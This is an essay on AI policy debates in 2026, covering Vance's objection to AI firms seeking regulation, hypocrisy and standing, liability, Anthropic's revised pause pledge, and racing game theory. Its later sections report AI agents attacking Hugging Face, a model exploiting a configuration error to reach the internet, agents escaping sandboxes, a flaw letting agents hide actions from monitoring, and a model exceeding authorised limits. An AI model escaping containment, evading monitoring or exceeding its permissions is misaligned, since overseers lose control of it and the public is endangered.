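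Vance's Trojan horse charge was about the companies' motives, so evidence about their lobbying could support or weaken it, but by 16 September he had moved to an objection that such evidence couldn't answer. On the All-In podcast, he said he didn't know Amodei well but that everybody he knew described him as very earnest, and he added, "It's not about regulatory capture". He then told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop, or build the defences if it was too late to stop. According to The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*, he also complained that businesses were desperate for tools to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and couldn't get them.

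Probably few of Vance's listeners wanted to hear that Amodei was sincere. David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, noted that the hosts had recently spent much of an episode portraying the alarm about AI as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* pointed out that Vance was also departing from President Trump, who wrote that week that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax.

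Once Vance has granted that Amodei means it, two arguments remain:

1. People who create a danger may not ask others to deal with it.
2. People who create a danger are responsible for ending it.

Someone can accept the second claim and reject the first. Parents are responsible if their child breaks a neighbour's window, but they can still ask the neighbour to recommend a glazier.

A less flattering reading of the remark is that either the companies are building a monster and should stop, or they aren't and nobody needs new rules. Two weeks later Vance said that AI turning into Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, was "just not gonna happen", so he may not have thought that anyone was building Frankenstein. But most of what governments regulate isn't monstrous and still needs rules. Airline passengers, for example, want someone other than the manufacturer to check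 that the plane is safe.

The dilemma is harder to escape for people who think the danger is extreme. Digi24 reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had suggested a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years. If an aircraft maker thought its next flight had that chance of killing everyone aboard, people would expect it to ground the plane regardless of what the regulator was doing.

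### Calling the fire brigade

The claim that people may not ask for help with a danger they created is hard to believe as a general rule. A man who leaves a pan of oil on the stove and sets fire to his kitchen should ring the fire brigade, even though the fire is his fault. If anything, he has a stronger duty to call than a passer-by does, because he knows what is burning.

Mary Shelley's novel doesn't support Vance's argument much here either. Victor Frankenstein tells nobody in authority about his creature for most of the book, and he lets a servant hang for a murder he is sure the creature committed. By the time he goes to a magistrate, it is too late to save most of the people he loves. He would have done better to ask for help as soon as the creature came to life.

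Vance could answer that the man in the kitchen isn't still pouring oil into the pan, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are still training models. That is a fair point. If the man were still pouring, we should think worse of him, but the firefighters should still put out the fire, and they would also have to take the oil away. A binding limit on training would do roughly the same thing as taking the oil away. Vance treats the companies' continued training as a reason to turn them away, but it is also a reason for the government to step in.

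It also matters that the companies are asking to be restrained. The public can reasonably resent someone who asks it to clean up after him, because he is trying to pass on a burden. Asking for restraint is different, though the person asking may hope it won't hurt. Amodei had given his own reason the day after his essay, in an interview clip posted by Rupar (2026). He said it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology, and that the government and the public needed to have a stake in it. On this view, some of the decisions about AI should never have been his. Telling him to look inward doesn't address that concern, because it leaves those decisions with him.

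### Is proposing a rule a way of blaming someone?

Vance's irritation may come from a thought about standing. G. A. Cohen began "Casting the First Stone" by describing how he heard the Israeli ambassador to Britain condemn Palestinian terrorism on the radio. Cohen did not want to defend terrorism, but he doubted that the ambassador was in a position to condemn it.

Cohen noticed that there are three ways to answer someone who condemns you. You can deny that you did it, justify or excuse it, or say that your critic is in no position to complain. The third answer leaves open whether you did wrong and whether somebody else could say so. Cohen's two retorts, "Look who's talking!" and "You're involved in it yourself", are both answers of the third kind.

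If Amodei condemned OpenAI for releasing models too fast, OpenAI could give both replies. Anthropic releases models fast too, and its releases are part of the reason OpenAI hurries. Cohen was especially interested in critics who have left the people they condemn without a reasonable alternative, and OpenAI might well claim that Anthropic has done this to it. But Vance was speaking for the government. Amodei had asked the government for a law and hadn't condemned it for building anything, so it has no condemnation to answer. Congress can still turn him down on the ground that the law is a bad idea.

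A proposal can include blame. For example, "This race is reckless, so we need a law" blames everyone who is racing. R. Jay Wallace, in a 2010 article on hypocrisy and the equal standing of persons, argued that people who blame others commit themselves to scrutinising their own conduct. Hypocrites don't honour that commitment. They expose others to disapproval while protecting themselves from it, as if their own interests counted for more.

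An executive who says that the whole industry, including his own company, is moving too fast isn't protecting himself in this way. Neither is one who proposes a limit that would apply to his own next model. But Wallace's account suggests a different complaint, that self-scrutiny should lead to a change in conduct. A colleague who arrives late and apologises every morning has examined his conduct, but his apologies stop impressing people when he keeps arriving late.

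On Fritz and Miller's more specific account, a hypocrite is disposed to blame others but not himself for breaking the same norm, and has no good reason for the difference. They think the right to blame rests on the equality of persons, which the hypocrite has in effect rejected. But he loses only the right to blame people for breaking that norm. If Amodei blamed rivals for hasty releases more readily than he blamed Anthropic for its own, he could lose the right to blame anyone for haste and still be entitled to blame a company that hid an accident.

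A critic applying this test would have to compare how an executive talks about a rival's failures with how he talks about his own company's. A proposal for a common rule doesn't reveal any such difference. It might even be a way of giving up the disposition to judge the two differently, since it gives the judgement to someone with no reason to favour Anthropic.

Other philosophers doubt that there is any standing to lose. Macalester Bell argued in 2013 that blame has several purposes, such as getting wrongdoers to see what they have done, and that a hypocrite's blame can serve them as well as anyone's. Daniela Dover, in "The Walk and the Talk" (2019), thought that we worry too much about hypocrisy because we picture criticism as a punishment or a lesson. If it is more like a conversation in which people work out together how to act, somebody who fails by his own standard can still take part.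 Both would let us think badly of the hypocrite, but neither thinks this justifies telling him to be quiet. If either is right, Vance's objection fails even if Amodei's proposal is full of blame.

We expect people to have some standing before they make demands, just as we do before they blame others. If a tenant who plays loud music until two in the morning bangs on a neighbour's door at midnight to complain about her television, she can tell him to go away. But if he proposes at the residents' meeting that nobody in the building may play music after eleven, the others will probably laugh and then may well vote for it. If they do, no one can ignore the rule on the grounds that he proposed it, because its authority comes from the vote.

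Amodei's request to Congress is like the proposal at the meeting. If Congress passed a law, OpenAI would have to obey it because Congress had passed it, whatever Amodei's record. His record could still be relevant to whether Congress believed his testimony about the danger.

### Requests that would cost a company its standing

The tenant would be in a much worse position if he lived on the third floor and proposed quiet hours only for the second floor. He still wouldn't be blaming anybody, but he would be exempting himself, which is the kind of unequal treatment that Wallace, and Fritz and Miller, object to in hypocritical blame. Their accounts can therefore apply to some proposals after all.

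A company could seek a law that applies to everyone on paper but mainly restricts its rivals. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful AI models could work this way. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run or modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their most valuable models. A ban would bind Anthropic too, but it would mostly forbid something that Anthropic doesn't do. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), a conservative commentary that welcomed Vance's remarks, argued that a central gatekeeper would make open development effectively impossible.

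Amodei denies wanting this. In August he replied to the investor Gavin Baker, who had blamed Amodei's warnings for a public backlash. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that reduce the advantages of the largest AI companies and leave smaller ones more room to compete, and that good regulation could preserve space for open-weight models while dealing with their risks (summarized in Arab48's *رئيس "أنثروبيك": الضوابط التنظيمية للذكاء الاصطناعي ضرورة للحد من المخاطر* (2026)). Whether the proposals match this description depends on their wording.

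Whether a rule would have stopped or delayed something the company wanted to do is a better test than whether the rule applies to the company. The table applies this test to some requests an AI company might make.

| Request | What it would cost the company | Can a critic object to the company's standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer needs approval for its next release | Possibly a delay | Hardly, since the company submits to the same judgement |
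| Nobody may publish the weights of powerful models | Almost nothing, if it never publishes them | Yes, if it offers the rule as a shared sacrifice |
| New models need approval but existing ones don't | Less than it costs a rival that is about to catch up | Yes, if the company is in the lead |
| The public pays for defences against AI attacks | Nothing, and it may sell the defences | Yes, because it helped create the danger |
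| A rival should be ashamed of releasing so soon | Nothing | Yes, if the company does the same |

Even a "yes" in the last column doesn't mean the request is bad. There may be excellent reasons to restrict the publication of dangerous weights, and a legislator would have to consider them no matter who raised the subject. She might also reasonably ask the company what it would give up in the same bill.

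She would need to see the bill first. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. The ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people take a draft bill as what its author is asking for, and that this was a very bad sign.

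Cimino's explanation is plausible, because a month isn't long to draft a law that nobody has written before. But it means Amodei had told the public that the industry must slow down while his company was giving Congress a text with no rules for doing so. Until those rules are written, nobody can check whether the slowdown he has in mind would slow down Anthropic.

### Whose job is it to end the danger?

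The claim that the makers are responsible is much stronger than the claim that they must not ask for help, and the makers accept that they are responsible. On the Tuesday of the same week, according to Digi24, Altman criticised the suggestion that a company would behave responsibly only if its competitors did, saying there should be no such condition.

When Vance tells the companies to look inward and not come to the government, he treats a maker's responsibility and a public rule as alternatives, but most industries have both. A restaurant is responsible for keeping its kitchen clean, to a standard it doesn't set alone, and a health inspector still visits. Few people would think that the cook had handed his duty over to the inspector, or that he would be shirking if he asked the council for more inspections.

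Vance also wanted the companies to give other businesses the tools to defend against their models. They could do that without a law, and it is a more practical request than shutting down. It is not quite as simple as he made it sound, because a system that can find holes in a bank's software for the bank can generally find them for a thief. Anthropic therefore has some reason to be careful about who gets it, though less when a hospital asks than when a stranger does. Townhall sympathized with Vance but didn't think the law should force a company to hand over tools that competitors could use against its products.

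After a White House meeting with technology executives on 30 September, Vance added, "If you're building a terrible, terrible thing, then stop and build something good." IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield* reported that he also wanted to rely on product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a faulty product, and on the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. He was wary of an AI version of the agencies that approve drugs and supervise aviation, because he thought most bureaucrats knew far less about AI than the people building it. But he allowed that the government could add to the existing rules if they failed, and that careful regulation could make people safer, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*.

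This view is more moderate than the Frankenstein remark. Courts and federal agencies are part of the government, so Vance's disagreement with Amodei is about whether the state should act mostly before or after an AI system has done harm.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and identified four factors that help decide between them. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator would, and it usually costs less to run because the state gets involved only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the company has a good chance of never being sued. Vance's remark about bureaucrats concerns the first factor, knowledge. He has a case there, though outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would weaken it.

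The point about payment counts against him, at least for the worst dangers. Suppose a company's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than its value, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If a precaution costing $3 billion a year would remove the risk, society should want the company to take it, but a company that cared only about its shareholders wouldn't. The numbers are invented, and executives care about more than money. But liability would have the same weakness for any disaster large enough to bankrupt the company that caused it, and it couldn't be enforced at all after a disaster that killed everyone.

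A company is also less likely to be sued when a criminal used its model to cause the harm. The hacker is the obvious defendant, if anyone can find him, and a victim who wanted to sue the developer would first have to show which model the hacker had used.

Vance also worried that new laws might shield the companies from liability. He warned against giving them anything like Section 230, which protects American websites from being sued over most of what their users post. In an interview with NBC, he compared the mood around AI to the panic over COVID-19 and said that the risks were real but that the response might not fit them. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reported him as saying that excessive regulation could end up protecting developers from liability. The worry is plausible, since OpenAI asked for legal protections in 2025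 in return for letting the government review its models. But it is an objection only to clauses that limit liability, and Congress could require safety tests while specifying that passing them is no defence in court.

Vance's position is least consistent on competition. He said on 30 September that he wanted the four or five biggest companies to compete rather than form a "unified cartel" against the consumer. His position implies that each company should stop if its work is too dangerous, but that the companies should neither agree among themselves to stop nor ask the government to stop them all. Each would then have to stop alone, and it is doubtful that this would achieve much. A law is the usual way for competitors to hold back together without forming a cartel. It also lets people outside the industry set the limits, which should appeal to someone who distrusts the companies.

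Vance has since asked for a law on AI himself. After the midterm elections, he told students at Samford University in Alabama that robots were threatening their freedom of speech, and he urged Congress to protect it. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* called his ideas contradictory. They can be partly reconciled, because he feared, among other things, censorship under the next Democratic president, which no AI company could prevent by changing its own conduct. His principle might then be that Congress should act on dangers that AI companies can't end by themselves. Amodei says that a reckless race between companies is such a danger.

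### The same charge, the opposite conclusion

JB Branch, who directs AI policy at the campaign group Public Citizen, shares Vance's complaint that the people who created the danger are now asking the government for help. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes him as saying that the companies can't release powerful AI systems, fight meaningful regulation and "then cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking". Yet he concludes that the government should impose binding rules on the companies, with independent oversight.

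Branch was replying to an open letter from dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which warned that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks carried out by AI. This was a different letter from the one in which employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down. The companies wanted governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI. Branch thought this plan would make Silicon Valley richer without protecting the public from the companies themselves.

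So the two men were objecting to different requests. The argument that people who create a danger shouldn't ask others to deal with it is much stronger against the cyberattack letter than against Amodei's essay, because the letter asks for public money and for wider use of a product that several of its signatories sell. The fire brigade comparison still applies, since a hospital needs protecting whoever is to blame, but it is reasonable to ask those who created the danger to pay.

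Vance accused the companies of building AI while asking for regulation, whereas Branch accused them of building it while resisting regulation. Each description fits some companies at some times. Branch's fits OpenAI in 2025 quite well, but Anthropic less well, because Anthropic endorsed California's safety law that year.

Branch's best argument is that if the threat is serious enough to demand urgent action from the government, it is serious enough to demand binding rules for the companies creating it. The argument relies on what the companies themselves say about the danger, so it would work just as well against a company that couldn't be accused of hypocrisy. It has a weakness, because the letter warned of attacks using models from around the world, and American rules wouldn't bind developers in other countries. But the signatories build some of the most capable models, so they would have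 trouble explaining why the danger justified spending on hospitals but no duties for them.

Vance and Branch can start from similar complaints and reach different conclusions because there is more than one way to resolve a mismatch between words and deeds. A company that warns about AI while building it could stop building it, stop warning about it, or accept a law that made its deeds match its words. To choose among these, Vance relies on further beliefs, such as that governments regulate badly in a panic and that courts can handle most of the harm. Branch relies on the belief that companies won't restrain themselves. A legislator has to judge those beliefs by looking at courts, agencies and companies, and she could do that without deciding whether the companies are hypocritical.

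Some of Vance's own critics did not address his argument. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called his position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The New Republic noted that the investor Peter Thiel and other technology billionaires had financed his rise. If this funding is a reason to doubt Vance's sincerity about holding companies responsible, it is the same kind of reason he gave for doubting the companies when he called their request a Trojan horse. Vance could correctly have replied that his funding didn't affect his argument.

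## Anthropic's pause pledge: whether collective restraint needs one company to stop first

JD Vance thinks a company whose work is too dangerous should stop, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic once promised something close to that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic has measures to keep the risk acceptably low.

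### The promise and its revision

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models needed stronger protection, for example against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't provide it in time, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer.

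That sentence makes no exception for competition. Later versions added one in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. PC Gamer's summary was that Anthropic saw little point in pausing while everybody else continued. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, both include an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

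The revised policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause unless it is well ahead of its rivals, which is when pausing is easiest. A company a year ahead could stop for three months and still lead, while one level with its rivals would fall behind. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead to be required to pause.

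Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. At least one critic says Anthropic employees repeatedly told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

Anthropic announced the change openly, so the charge of deceit seems too strong. But when a company promises to pause and then, before it has to, makes the pause depend on what its competitors do, people may be slower to believe its next promise.

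In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed this conditional commitment as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that prompted Vance's reply, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

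He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Studying the dangers of 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

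His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access close to that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Step 1 is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei wrote that parts of step 2 would need government support for legal reasons, and he wanted an American antitrust waiver. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear.

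Amodei doesn't want everyone to stop, which critics who tell him to stop first often overlook. He wrote that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

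Of the three reasons, only the worry about authoritarian states involves a collective action problem. The other two would apply even if every developer agreed to pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei wouldn't, he can't use OpenAI to explain his refusal to pause, though he can still cite competition as the reason Anthropic doesn't slow down more than it has.

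### Altman's objection

Altman welcomed the September essay but objected to making a company's good behaviour depend on its rivals'. He didn't think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more confidence in its work, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". As an example of acting alone, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run it expects to make a model much more capable.

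He is right about recklessness. A haulage firm mustn't send out lorries with bad brakes, even if every other firm does and customers won't wait. But if the owner thinks the national speed limit for lorries is too high, she can campaign to lower it while her drivers still drive at the current limit. Driving at that limit isn't reckless, even if a lower one would save lives.

A critic has to decide whether training frontier models at the present speed is more like driving with bad brakes or driving under a speed limit that is too high. The question is awkward for Amodei because he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless and that the industry must slow down. If he thinks Anthropic's pace is reckless now, under Altman's principle he should slow down regardless of what OpenAI does, but if he thinks it is merely faster than ideal, he can wait for a rule.

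Altman's principle also applies to him. He said that pacing would mean accepting slower progress but would be well worth it. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

### Two games

Whether waiting for others is a reasonable precaution depends partly on what a company would gain by racing alone. Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a score. Suppose there are two companies, each of which can pace or race, and higher scores are better. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios applied to the AI companies, the scores might be:

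| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

If the rival paces, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had paced.

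Suppose a government fines any company that races 2 points. Racing then brings 2 instead of 4 if the rival paces, and −1 instead of 1 if the rival also races. Pacing is now better whatever the rival does, so both companies pace and get 3. A company that races today and lobbies for the fine is therefore consistent, since it is doing the best it can under the present rules and asking for rules that would leave it better off. The case would be different if the company wanted only its rival to be fined, because it would then be hoping to race while the rival paced and get 4.

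Companies also choose more than once. Suppose each paces as long as the other does, but races for ever after a single breach. A company that breaks the arrangement gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, when it could have had 3 in each. If each round counts for a fraction *d* as much as the one before, pacing is at least as good when:

3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3.

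Most companies care about next year at least a third as much as this year. But mutual restraint works only if each company can see what the other is doing and there is a next round in which to retaliate. Companies train their AI in private, and if one company's AI learned to build its own successors without human help, that company's lead might grow so quickly that retaliation would come too late.

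The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, has different scores:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | Company 4, rival 4 | Company 0, rival 3 |
| **Company races** | Company 3, rival 0 | Company 2, rival 2 |

Here a company prefers to pace if its rival does. It races only because it fears being left behind, like a passenger in Aikin's train robbery who would gladly rush the robber if he were sure the others would join him. If *p* is the chance that the rival will pace, pacing scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

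In this game, a credible first move can be enough to get both companies to pace. Once the rival sees that the company is pacing, it gets 4 by following and 3 by racing, so it follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same move would leave the company with 0, because the rival would race to get 4.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody has to stop first if one company can make a conditional commitment that its rival believes. Suppose Anthropic could bind itself to pace if OpenAI paced and to race if OpenAI raced. OpenAI would then get 3 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it would pace. This requires Anthropic to see what OpenAI is doing and respond before OpenAI has gained much.

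It isn't clear which game the companies are playing, and different executives may see different scores. An executive who thinks the winner of the race will dominate the world economy sees something like a prisoner's dilemma, but one who thinks the race could kill everyone, including the winners, should give racing alone a low score. So the more literally an executive means his warnings, the closer he should be to the assurance game, and the less he can use the prisoner's dilemma as an excuse. He has one good reply if he thinks that his rival will race anyway and that the danger will be smaller with the more careful company in front.

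### What one company could achieve by stopping

In an invented example, five companies build frontier models. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if all of them race, 9.5% if only one stops, and 2% if a rule binds all five.

Stopping alone reduces the risk by half a percentage point, while the rule reduces it by eight. If the company can raise the chance of getting the rule by more than 6.25 percentage points by staying in the industry and campaigning, it does more good by staying, because 6.25% of eight points is half a point. (This assumes that there would be no chance of a rule without it.)

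But half a point is not negligible. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, stopping would save 40 million lives on average.

The next table changes the effect of stopping and keeps the other figures the same.

| What happens if one company stops | Risk afterwards | Increase in the chance of a rule that would do as much good |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals take over almost all its work | 9.9% | 1.25 points |
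| Rivals take over much of its work | 9.5% | 6.25 points |
| It is one of five equal companies, and nobody takes over its work | 8.4% | 20 points |
| It is one of two equal companies, and nobody takes over its work | 6% | 50 points |
| It was the most careful, and careless rivals grow in its place | 10.5% | None needed |

A single company's campaign rarely makes a law 50 percentage points more likely, so a company in the fourth row should probably stop. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, already dominate the frontier. If so, they are closer to the fourth row, although Google would presumably try to fill any gap they left.

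Amodei believes that Anthropic belongs in the last row. He founded it on the theory that total risk could be lower with a careful company in the field than without one, because competitors would copy its practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell this to the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies take much more interest in the practice. But he concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic makes others join both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence. If Anthropic's practices are still far too weak, spreading them does not make up for drawing others into the second race.

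The calculation also treats the danger as something that somebody will build sooner or later, which doesn't describe accidents. Suppose each of the five companies has an independent 2% chance of disastrously losing control of its own agents. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company stops, it falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, as long as the others don't take over its experiments. So a company that can't contain its own agents should stop running them even if its rivals won't, and Altman's principle is most convincing in this case.

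### Individual duty in a collective problem

Philosophers have argued about this kind of problem mostly in connection with the climate. In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a petrol-guzzling car just for fun on a sunny Sunday. He thought global warming was serious and that governments had to act. But he considered many moral principles and found none that convincingly made the drive wrong, and he argued that the harm would happen with or without it. He thought his real duty was to get the government to do its job.

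Amodei could say the same, but another of Sinnott-Armstrong's examples poses more of a problem for him. Five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would have been enough. If a sixth joins in, he makes no difference to the passenger, yet he still helps to cause the death. Sinnott-Armstrong counts him as a cause because he intends harm and is doing something unusual, whereas a Sunday driver does something ordinary and means no harm. Anthropic means no harm either, but training a frontier model is highly unusual.

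Replying to Sinnott-Armstrong in 2010, Marion Hourdequin argued that integrity requires people to act in line with the political change they work for, so someone who campaigns for climate laws should also cut her own emissions. She added that people notice what others do and adjust, so one person's example can have an effect beyond her own emissions. Amodei's race to the top also depends on others responding to an example.

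On Hourdequin's view, Amodei should live by the rules he proposes as far as he can. In his November essay, he asked Congress to stop companies from using a new frontier model to develop a more capable one for the first 60 to 90 days, with exceptions for safety work. He doesn't propose shutting Anthropic down, so this view doesn't require him to do so. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but someone who insisted on integrity would ask why it doesn't wait 60 days.

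Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) suggests an answer. Writing about the duty to help others, Murphy argued that people must do their fair share but needn't make up for those who do nothing. Morality can demand no more sacrifice from you than it would if everyone complied. Suppose a 60-day wait would cost each company $1 billion if all had to observe it. If Anthropic waited alone, it would also lose customers, and each day might cost four times as much. On this view, Anthropic would then have to wait at most 15 days, at a cost of $1 billion.

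Amodei didn't calculate the 14 days this way, but the example shows how a company could do its full share and still fall well short of the rule it wants. It also shows that a fair share is more than nothing, so a company can't use its rivals' inaction to justify making no sacrifice.

However, Murphy's limit applies to helping others, not to harming them. If ten farmers are poisoning a river, one of them can't fulfill his duty by giving up only as much profit as a fair rule would have cost him and still dumping the rest of his poison. People who think frontier companies endanger everyone will say the companies are in that farmer's position.

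G. A. Cohen, who questioned the Israeli ambassador's right to condemn terrorism, also wrote *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He asked how people who think wealth should be shared equally can keep so much of it. One familiar answer is that equality is the state's responsibility, so a person can favour higher taxes without donating to the treasury. A donation would hardly change the distribution of wealth and would leave the donor worse off than equally rich neighbours who gave nothing. Cohen took such answers seriously but didn't think they easily justified keeping the money, because it would still do a great deal for whoever received it.

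The tax analogy justifies less for an AI company than its defenders suppose. Someone who supports higher taxes but doesn't donate leaves the treasury as it was, while a company that trains a frontier model adds to the danger it wants the law to reduce. A closer comparison would be a factory owner who supports a pollution tax while his own factory pollutes. His position is consistent, but we would still expect him to fit the cheap filters now, and to shut the factory if its smoke were killing people next door.

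### The pauses of 2026

In their July open letter, the employees acknowledged that competitive pressure made it too risky for any company to slow down alone. But Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down or stopped something on their own during 2026, which provides some evidence about how far that is true.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | General release of its Mythos model | About four months | Sales of its Opus models |
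| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Preparation for other products |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Public products |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
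| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and existing products |

OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used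 to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. All three of OpenAI's decisions responded to something its own models had done, so they are closer to holding back a faulty product than to slowing AI development in general.

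Anthropic's delay comes closer to pacing. The company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models. Smaller research projects continued (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*), and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up part of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

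Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when training began. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. As Tech Trenches conceded, a false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the delay was probably real. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway.

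The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. It raised $81.3 billion from its share sale after mentioning the delay in its prospectus, and its shares rose about 9% on the day of the essay, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have contributed little to the rise.

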